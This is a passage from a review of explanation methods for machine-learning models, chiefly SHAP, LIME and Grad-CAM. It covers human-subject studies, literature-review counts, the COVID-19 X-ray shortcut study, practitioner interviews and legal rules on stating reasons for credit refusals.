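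Neither SHAP nor LIME significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, compared with the score alone. Decisions took 16 seconds longer on average with SHAP, and about six of those seconds came from analysts passing on more payments (3.2%, up from 2.2%). The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations, and this increase was significant for LIME. They also rated the available information as high quality more often, 68% of the time with LIME and 64% with SHAP, compared with 54% with the score alone.

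The researchers also showed the analysts explanations made of randomly chosen features. The analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated the information much lower, but lost revenue was 9.0%, about the same as with the score alone. Neither good nor bad explanations had much influence on decisions in this task. Galinkin argues that people tend to trust an algorithm even when its explanations are random, though these analysts could recognise the random explanations.

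LIME's explanations varied little. In 2021, they used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. An explanation that is nearly the same for every payment can't help much in telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones. Simulated users in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) also did worse with LIME than with SHAP on this task.

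Both studies relied on the same three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. In 2022, they saw SHAP before any other explanation method and the random features near the end. Some of the delay with SHAP may therefore have occurred because the explanation was new on the screen and the analysts had not yet learned to ignore it.

### What clinicians say and what they decide

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues tested SHAP with five anaesthetists. Their system, Prescience, uses boosted trees rather than a deep network. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes how it takes data from operating-room sensors, predicts the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and explains the risk factors. On recorded operations, the anaesthetists judged this risk better with the system than without it. But Amarasinghe and colleagues object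 that the anaesthetists never saw the risk score without the explanation. The score alone could account for the whole improvement, as the fraud studies illustrate.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia. They add that clinicians rarely use these models at the bedside and that no standard framework exists for evaluating the explanations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. A study of that size can easily miss a moderate improvement in diagnoses.

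Several studies from 2026 report favourable opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. The survey did not measure whether they diagnosed patients better or noticed wrong predictions. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's coloured bars, although one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. They often found that the explanations matched their experience, which is reassuring, but a model's mistakes can also look plausible.

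*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules. Nurses who used the explanations more were also more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may be more willing to look at explanations. The researchers did not test whether the nurses read the explanations correctly, so regular use does not show that they understood them.

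In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other methods for explaining a model that predicts the need for hospital admission. They generally rated SHAP as the easiest to understand and act on. They also followed the AI's recommendations 86% of the time on average, which the researchers consider a sign of possible over-reliance. This figure alone doesn't establish over-reliance, because following the recommendations that often is reasonable if they are right at least as often. How often clinicians reject wrong recommendations would be a more useful measure.

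Preferences can also depend on presentation more than on the attribution method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported understanding Occlusion-1 better and trusting it more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, so participants probably preferred reading text to charts.

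In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians rated plain-language explanations written by a language model as clearer than raw SHAP data, giving the explanations an average score of 8.1 and the raw data 6.4. Clearer wording can make a correct attribution easier to use, but it can also make a wrong one more persuasive, and readers can't tell from a clarity rating which of these has happened.

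People can also make better decisions without feeling that they understand the system better. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with an AI system that included explanations. One version listed the contribution of each feature, as SHAP and LIME do. Participants rated their understanding of this version at 4.97 and of the Centor score, an established checklist for strep throat, at 5.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

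Some newer experiments follow a single decision through several stages. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), online participants give an answer, see the AI's suggestion and any explanation, and then answer again. The suggestions are right in 11 of 15 cases, so the researchers can count how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. The second round uses SHAP with a linear model, so even a clear effect would need a separate test with a deep network. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages to separate their effects, and concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

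## How often SHAP and LIME are studied

Literature reviews partly support the reputation of SHAP and LIME as the most investigated explanation methods. Among studies that explain models of tabular data, SHAP is usually by far the most common method, and LIME is often second. For deep networks that classify medical images, most reviews find that Grad-CAM, a method designed for image networks, is far more common than either. These reviews mainly count how often researchers use a method, not how often they investigate whether it works.

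### How reviews count methods

*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) is a systematic review of 512 articles. The reviewers recorded which explanation methods each article used, and SHAP and LIME were the most common for explaining single predictions, with SHAP ahead. To find the articles, they searched the Web of Science database for articles published between January 2021 and February 2024 that mentioned "explainable artificial intelligence" or "XAI", together with a word beginning with "application" or "process". They kept 512 of the 664 articles found.

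Most of the rejected articles presented a new method or a general classification of methods without a specific application. A paper that proves a theorem about SHAP would probably be rejected too, so the ranking reflects which explanation methods people choose to apply, not how much research there is on the methods.

Search terms also bias which methods a review finds. Researchers can read a small decision tree or logistic regression directly, and the same review notes that they often don't list it as an explanation method. A search for "explainable AI" therefore misses many studies that use these models. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, added terms such as "prototype" and "interpretable module" to their search. Of the 14 studies they included, six used networks designed to be interpretable, five added heat maps or similar attributions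 after training, and three used feature-level methods such as SHAP.

Inclusion rules can have an even larger effect. Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found SHAP in 35 of 44 articles from 2017 to 2023, with LIME second. The review's subtitle refers to biomedical imaging, but only eight of the articles concern healthcare, while ten concern civil engineering. The reviewers left out studies of raw images or text without numerical features, and studies whose only explanation was a Grad-CAM heat map. Grad-CAM, SHAP's main competitor for images, therefore had little chance of appearing. They also excluded conference papers, then dropped 108 of the remaining 152 articles because their journals did not rank in the top quarter of their field.

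*Interpreting artificial intelligence models* (Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud, 2024) reviews only applications of LIME and SHAP to the detection of Alzheimer's disease. It shows that researchers are interested in these two methods specifically, but because it covers no others, it cannot show whether other methods are more common.

Percentages also depend on whether a review counts studies or uses of a method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 review, counts uses, so a study with three methods counts three times. Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses, or 47%. The uses come from 61 studies, so if no study was counted more than once for Grad-CAM, the method appeared in 59% of studies.

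*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 40 systematic reviews published between 1992 and 2023. Its grids record whether any research exists for a combination such as heat maps and image data. One paper and a thousand papers produce the same entry, so the grids can reveal gaps in research but cannot rank SHAP and LIME by how often they are studied. Adding up the totals of separate reviews could count the same article more than once.

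Citation and download totals are hard to interpret. A paper may cite LIME only to criticise it, and automated systems may download the same software package every time they rebuild a program.

### Tabular data and tree ensembles

Several reviews of particular fields confirm SHAP's lead on tabular data. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*, Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024) examined 138 articles from 2005 to 2022, 44% of them on credit management. The three most common approaches were SHAP, other measures of feature importance, and rule-based methods, so LIME was not among them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* covers 30 studies published since 2017. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) covers imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026) covers about 65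 studies, only 22 of which used an explanation method.

| Subject of the review | Studies | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data in several fields | 44 | 35 (80%) | second place |
| Finance | 138 | 27 (20%) | 5 (4%) |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 13 (43%) | 5 (17%) |
| Healthcare | 36 | about 21 (58%) | about 11 (31%) |
| Lifestyle and health, studies with explanations | 22 | 21 (95%) | 1 (5%) |

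The finance figures come from counting the articles that Černevičienė and Kabašinskas list under each method. The figures are low partly because the reviewers put articles that combine several methods in a separate category, and partly because their review also covers models that need no added explanation. The review's early starting date has less effect on the figures, since 80% of the articles appeared between 2020 and 2022.

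SHAP leads LIME in every row, but by very different margins. SHAP is about twice as common as LIME in the healthcare review, where many studies use more than one method. LIME hardly appears in the lifestyle review, which also found a marked rise in the use of explanation methods, particularly SHAP, in 2025.

Much of this use is on models other than deep networks. In the breast cancer review, 12 of the 13 SHAP studies explained ensembles, mostly of decision trees, and the other used logistic regression. Nine of the 12 involved XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. In finance, 13 of the 27 SHAP articles explained boosted trees or random forests, five explained neural networks, eight used several kinds of model, and one concerned portfolio optimisation.

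A SHAP study can start from images without explaining an image network. In one of the breast cancer studies, researchers calculated texture measurements from ultrasound images and gave them to an ensemble of trees. SHAP then ranked the measurements, which were columns in a table rather than pixels or superpixels.

The breast cancer review wrongly concludes that no study applied SHAP to a deep network. It assigns each study to a single method, although some used two. One study in the Grad-CAM group also used DeepSHAP to explain a network that classified mammograms. Another in that group also used LIME, and one in the LIME group also used SHAP. When these second methods are counted, at least 15 studies used SHAP and at least six used LIME. SHAP still leads and is still used mostly on tree models.

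In the broad review of 512 articles, 59% used neural networks and 37% used tree-based models, but these figures do not show which models SHAP was used to explain. The totals could be the same if most of the network studies used heat maps and most of the tree studies used SHAP.

### Image networks and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the internal structure of a convolutional network to produce a heat map for a chosen class. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each of which records where in the image a pattern was detected. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, which measures how strongly the class score responds to that grid, and adds up the weighted grids. An older method, CAM, works similarly but requires a particular arrangement of the final layers.

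Grad-CAM takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network, while LIME's default for images is 1,000 forward passes. Researchers can also apply Grad-CAM to an existing convolutional network without retraining it. But its map is coarse, and it needs access to the network's internals.

Three reviews from 2026 found that Grad-CAM was studied far more often than SHAP or LIME. They are the dental review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers studies of ordinary photographs of the mouth.

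| Images | Basis of the count | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 76 uses of a method | 36 (47%) | 6 (8%) |
| Three-dimensional medical scans | 32 studies | 21 (66%), including CAM variants | 2 (6%) |
| Photographs of the mouth | 47 studies with explanations | 31 (66%) | 3 (6%) |

In a review of 127 studies of mouth photographs, LIME appeared in only one study, and 80 studies described no explanation method. Even Grad-CAM appeared in less than a quarter of the studies.

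Other gradient-based and backward-passing methods are used less often than Grad-CAM, but sometimes as often as SHAP or more often. In the review of three-dimensional scans, five studies used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output to the input, and four used integrated gradients or simpler gradient maps.

The gap is smaller in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026). Of 305 studies that explained a model after training, 163 (53%) used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, and 111 (36%) used feature-relevance methods such as SHAP and LIME. Some of the 111 may have applied these methods to measurements calculated from images, as in the ultrasound study. Pesapane and colleagues found that mammography researchers mainly used heat maps for image networks and SHAP for calculated measurements.

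*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) covers 213 studies, of which only 40 used an explanation method. The review lists 15 of these 40 individually. Among the 15, SHAP appears four times and Grad-CAM and LIME three times each, while eight entries don't name the method. These numbers are too small to rank the three methods by how often they are used.

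The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that SHAP and LIME are the most common methods for deep image classifiers. But it comes mainly from medicine, so it applies less to networks that classify everyday photographs. It also applies little to text, where Grad-CAM has no comparable advantage because language models usually have no convolutional layers.

### Why SHAP is popular

SHAP and LIME can explain almost any model, so a researcher comparing a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network can use the same method for all three. Free software makes both easy to add to an existing analysis. SHAP also has a fast exact algorithm for trees, and according to the breast cancer review, this is probably why it is often used with XGBoost.

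SHAP's software also combines explanations of single predictions into summaries of a whole dataset. The most common charts in the lifestyle review were bar plots and beeswarm plots. Each row of a beeswarm plot represents a feature, and each dot's position in the row shows that feature's attribution for one person. These charts suit medical papers about risk factors, whose readers want to know what matters across all patients. LIME's main output is a separate list for each patient.

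The 2024 review of applications suggests that SHAP's mathematical guarantees may explain its lead over LIME, which has drawn criticism because repeated runs can give different results. This is plausible, but the reviewers did not ask researchers why they chose SHAP. The axioms also do not specify the value function, and a user who accepts the software's default may never learn which one it uses. Habit could be another reason, since a method already used in many papers is easier to justify to a journal.

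### Few users check the explanations

Most users don't test explanations, so popularity is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if they did and abandoned methods that failed. The 2024 review recorded how each of the 512 articles it covered evaluated its explanations.

| Evaluation of the explanations | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Anecdotal evidence | 20% |
| Opinion of experts in the field | 8% |
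| Quantitative measures | 19% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some articles used more than one kind of evaluation. More than half of the articles did not evaluate the explanations, and articles that used numerical measures were almost as common as those that relied on anecdotes. These detailed figures don't match the review's abstract, which describes most studies as relying on anecdote or expert opinion.

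Anecdotal evidence usually means a few examples that look reasonable, such as a cancer model for which SHAP ranks age and tumour size highest. An expert can recognise an implausible explanation, but usually cannot tell from a chart whether the model relies on the listed features.

Newer and more specialised reviews report similar gaps. None of the articles reviewed in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* (2026) measured whether explanations were faithful or stayed stable when the input changed. Hettikankanamage and colleagues found that many of the 44 articles they reviewed included computational checks, but none included a structured test of whether people could use the explanations. Of the 14 mammography studies, five only judged whether explanations looked plausible, seven measured the quality of explanations on their own data, and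 two measured it on data from elsewhere. None tested whether explanations helped radiologists.

Grad-CAM's popularity is also poor evidence that its heat maps are reliable. Pesapane and colleagues describe a mammography benchmark that tested whether the strongest point of a heat map fell inside a box radiologists had drawn around the lesion. Grad-CAM succeeded in about 41% of cases and two of its variants in 30% and 35%, even though the classifier performed acceptably. As in the malaria test of superpixels, a miss does not prove that the heat map is unfaithful. But a doctor who treats the strongest point as the location of the lesion would be wrong more often than right.

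## Use in medicine, security, credit and law

Reports from practice can show that an explanation exposed a fault in a classifier, but not how often explanations miss faults, because unnoticed faults go unreported. They are more convincing when the researchers also confirmed the fault without relying on the explanation, as in a study of COVID-19 detection.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups published deep networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what they learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with 112,120 images without the disease from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label. In their second dataset,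 images with and without the disease came from the same region of Spain.

Networks trained on either dataset did well on new images from that dataset but much worse on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

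These tests showed that the networks relied on something other than the disease, but they did not show what it was. DeGrave and colleagues therefore computed expected gradients, the SHAP-related method that compares an image with many baselines. Their baselines were training images without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

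The researchers then edited images to test two of these suspicions. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, and moved the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The last column follows from the reported p-values.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
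|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's letters | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's letters | −5.63 | about 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved up | +6.57 | about 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

These edits involve only a few images, but they confirm that the networks responded to features with no medical meaning. Generative networks were also used to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. They changed the letters and image borders, but also the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

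Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also exists there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it without losing accuracy.

DeGrave and colleagues found the problem by testing on other hospitals' images, used the maps to identify possible causes, and confirmed them by editing images. Averaging all the images from each source also revealed the differences in letters and borders, without any explanation method. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals.

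### Why the edits were necessary

More recent evidence suggests the maps are weaker on their own. *Feature salience*, the 2026 watermark study described earlier, included expected gradients among its methods. In one of its training sets, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in a third set, none did.

The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, because their AUC (the probability of ranking a random dog image above a random cat image) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Yet whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area, while the choice of training set explained at most 3%.

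Some of the importance the maps gave to the watermark may be correct. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images, but 0.85 when most dog images and few cat images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark probably affected their output. Even so, a developer could not have told from the maps which networks had learned the shortcut. Similarly, a bright letter on an X-ray map is a reason to swap the letter and rerun the network, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the letter.

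The lung-cancer study *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* compares the LIME maps of three networks that read the same CT scans. The networks' predictions had correlations above 0.99, but their maps had correlations below 0.26. The paper concludes that the networks' predictions agreed even though the networks relied on different parts of the scans. That may be right, but LIME's maps also vary between runs on a single network, so interpreting the 0.26 requires knowing the correlation between two such runs. The data came from one site, and the paper recommends trying other explanation methods.

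### When a correct explanation adds little

*A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, a 2026 study of children's respiratory diseases in Indian hospital records, found that one text field had unusually large SHAP values. The field contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which largely gave away the diagnosis. After the researchers removed it, the top features included age, blood oxygen and breathing rate. These are medically plausible, but plausible features can still carry leaked information, and the researchers warn that SHAP can't rule out other leaks of this kind.

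A 2026 review of kidney-disease models, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, notes that SHAP and LIME may highlight variables closely tied to how the disease is defined. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from a filtration rate calculated from blood creatinine. If a model receives the creatinine level, SHAP can correctly rank it first without giving a doctor new information. Few of the reviewed studies used such methods, and those that did rarely checked whether clinicians found the explanations useful.

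In other cases, a simpler model makes the explanation unnecessary. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a 2026 study of stroke patients, trained eight kinds of model at one hospital and tested them at another. The complex models distinguished delayed patients from others about as well as logistic regression did. The researchers suggest that regression estimates and the observed risks of patient groups may be more useful to health services than SHAP values, which are neither probabilities nor causal effects.

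### Gene activity

In biology, researchers often use attributions to generate hypotheses. Chen, Lundberg and Lee applied DeepSHAP to two fully connected networks that took the activity of thousands of genes as input. One detected Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.96, and the other predicted the tumour stage of breast cancers with an AUC of 0.93.

A list of thousands of attributions is hard to read, so the researchers also added up the attributions within each known group of genes that work together. Because a gene can belong to several groups, this would count some contributions more than once, so they rescaled the sums to restore the correct total. A residual collects the contributions of genes that belong to no group.

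They then compared the results with earlier research. Other studies had linked UBE2C, one of the top genes in the breast cancer network, to tumour size. For Alzheimer's disease, the highlighted groups included energy-producing reactions that are known to be disturbed in patients' brains. Support for the individual Alzheimer's genes is less direct, since the studies cited for SERPINA3 and UBTD2 concern prion diseases and another form of dementia.

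Matches like these are encouraging but easy to find, because the literature links many genes to some disease. Checking the same number of randomly chosen genes would show how many matches to expect by chance. Changing a gene's activity in cells would give stronger evidence, but it would test the biological hypothesis, not whether DeepSHAP had described the network correctly.

### Engineers as the main users

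*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the first large interview study of explanations in companies, found that few explanations reached the people affected by a model. The study interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations, including about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. In organisations that used these tools, Shapley values were the most common kind of feature attribution. Engineers used explanations mainly to debug models and check them before release.

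One firm in the study helped banks explain credit-risk models. Before a model went into use, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the features a person would use. The firm rejected LIME because LIME's explanations often didn't match human intuition. This mismatch is weak evidence against LIME, since an accurate explanation of a faulty model should look strange.

The firm also converted attributions into percentages, in statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Readers could easily misinterpret these percentages, because the conversion ignores signs when it adds up the total. With attributions of +3, −2 and +1, for example, the first feature would get 50%, although the three together change the score by only 2.

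Companies said they did not show explanations to customers because the explanations could reflect accidental correlations, some took too long to compute, and some could reveal private data. Staff also treated expert judgement as the standard, so an expert often had to approve an explanation before anyone else saw it.

An explanation can also help an attacker. At one company in the study, engineers tested a classifier of users' posts by using gradients to rank the words in a post, then altering the most important ones until the classification changed. The fewer words they had to alter, the easier the classifier was to fool. Someone trying to get an abusive post past the filter could use the same ranking. Security analysts also can't assume a ranking is reliable, given how much LIME and SHAP disagreed in the audit of intrusion detection.

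Some of the data scientists wanted to know how changes in incoming data affected a model after release. Chen, Lundberg and Lee demonstrated one approach with a boosted-tree model that predicts mortality. They converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data, as if someone had changed the form. The attributions for the predictions still looked roughly normal. When they explained the model's error for each person, weight stood out among people who had died, because the model treated a higher weight as a sign of survival. The unit error was not clearly visible among people who had survived, because it made the correct prediction more confident.

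### Newer surveys of practitioners

Use has grown since then, but checking has not kept up. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 42 practitioners. Only one reported using explanations in a live product to increase trust. Others distrusted the tools, and two had the impression that explanations got worse as models gained features or parameters. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, describes wider use since 2023, with practitioners increasingly adapting SHAP and LIME to show the features and outputs that matter to their audience.

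For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language software, five of them academics. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs. Eleven considered their explanation methods insufficient for their goals. They mentioned slow computation, poorly maintained software and the lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations. They also found the usual methods impractical for large language models.

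Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Participants could choose several answers to most questions.

| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 71% |
| Wanted to debug a model | 53% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 9% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 53% |
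| Chose a method because it was popular | 47% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 24% |
| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 76% |

The favourable last row is hard to interpret alongside the two above it. Explanations can help with debugging even if nobody measures their quality, because an engineer can test a suspected fault directly. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

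Researchers emphasize different uses of explanations from those Bhatt and colleagues observed in practice. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) reviews 219 papers from 2020 to 2025 on explanations at every stage of building and running a model. Most of the papers concern models already in use, particularly monitoring and decision support. Checks before release, the main use in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, receive much less attention. The review used only the first ten pages of results for each Google Scholar search, so it covers prominent research rather than all of it. It also found that few researchers had properly validated the reliability of their explanation methods.

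### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This adverse action notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

Under the official comments of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The comments set no fixed number of reasons, but describe more than four as unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the comments also require lenders to include every factor that was a principal reason, and let them choose how to identify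 the reasons.

In 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular stating that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 ended liability under Regulation B for practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the withdrawal nor the new rule removed the duty to give accurate reasons.

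### From attributions to stated reasons

The procedure described earlier, which ranks groups of features (factors) by Baseline Shapley, comes from the Wells Fargo paper *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Because the baseline is a single approved profile, six factors require only 2⁶ = 64 scores, so exact values are practical even for a deep network.

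The choice of profile can change the notice. In a fictitious model, the log odds of default rise by 0.03 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 0.4 for each late payment, and fall by 0.1 for each year of credit history. The applicant uses 90% of her credit, has made two late payments and has a three-year history. The two approved profiles have no late payments. One has 70% of the available credit in use and a five-year history, and the other has 10% in use and a 20-year history.

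| Factor | Attribution, barely approved profile | Attribution, very strong profile |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Late payments | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Length of history | 0.2 | 1.7 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit use in the first case, and credit use and a short history in the second. Both sets of attributions are exact, and the model has no interactions. The strong profile in the Wells Fargo paper's own illustration uses a favourable 75th-percentile value for each feature.

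Chen, Lundberg and Lee show the same effect in a network that predicts mortality. Age and sex dominate the explanation of a 74-year-old man's prediction when he is compared with the general population, but when he is compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters and his physical activity matters much more. The researchers recommend choosing comparison groups by traits that people can't change.

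Attributions to groups of features can also be too coarse to support a specific reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages Baseline Shapley values over several approved applicants and again treats groups of features as units. A large attribution for the credit card group doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. The paper also notes that attributions can add up exactly even if the lender chose unsuitable applicants for comparison.

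Baseline Shapley meets one legal requirement well, because it assigns zero to any factor that the model doesn't use. Conditional SHAP values don't guarantee this, so a notice based on them could list a factor that the lender never scored. LIME is also risky if it samples its masks, since two runs could give the same applicant different reasons. None of these methods determines which factors are "principal", especially when factors interact.

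Some lenders also lack access to part of the calculation, because their models use a credit score from another company that keeps its own model secret. KernelSHAP and LIME would need to run both models together to trace a refusal to the applicant's data. With DeepSHAP, the lender can calculate how much the outside score contributed, and the scoring company can divide that contribution among its own inputs. The two companies still have to agree on the baseline applicants.

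### Bank supervision and European law

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that a model is sound. Bhatt and colleagues cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which predates both SHAP and LIME. Under this guidance, banks are expected to assess a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes. Attributions can help banks assess conceptual soundness by revealing that a model relies on an implausible feature. The financial firms in the interviews also wanted to know whether small changes to the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output. SHAP values don't measure that, so a bank has to change the inputs and run the model again.

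The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this right entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

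A list of SHAP values could help explain which data mattered, but it doesn't answer the question the Court suggested. Answering that directly requires changing the data and running the model again, as with the loan applicant's question about income. LIME estimates something closer to this, but its estimate is only as good as its surrogate's fit to the model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe a method. An attribution could identify some of the main elements, but the organisation would also have to explain, for instance, what cut-off it applied and whether an employee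 could overrule the score. Before Article 86 applied, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed specialists who found it hard to work out what the Act would require of them and asked for precise specifications.
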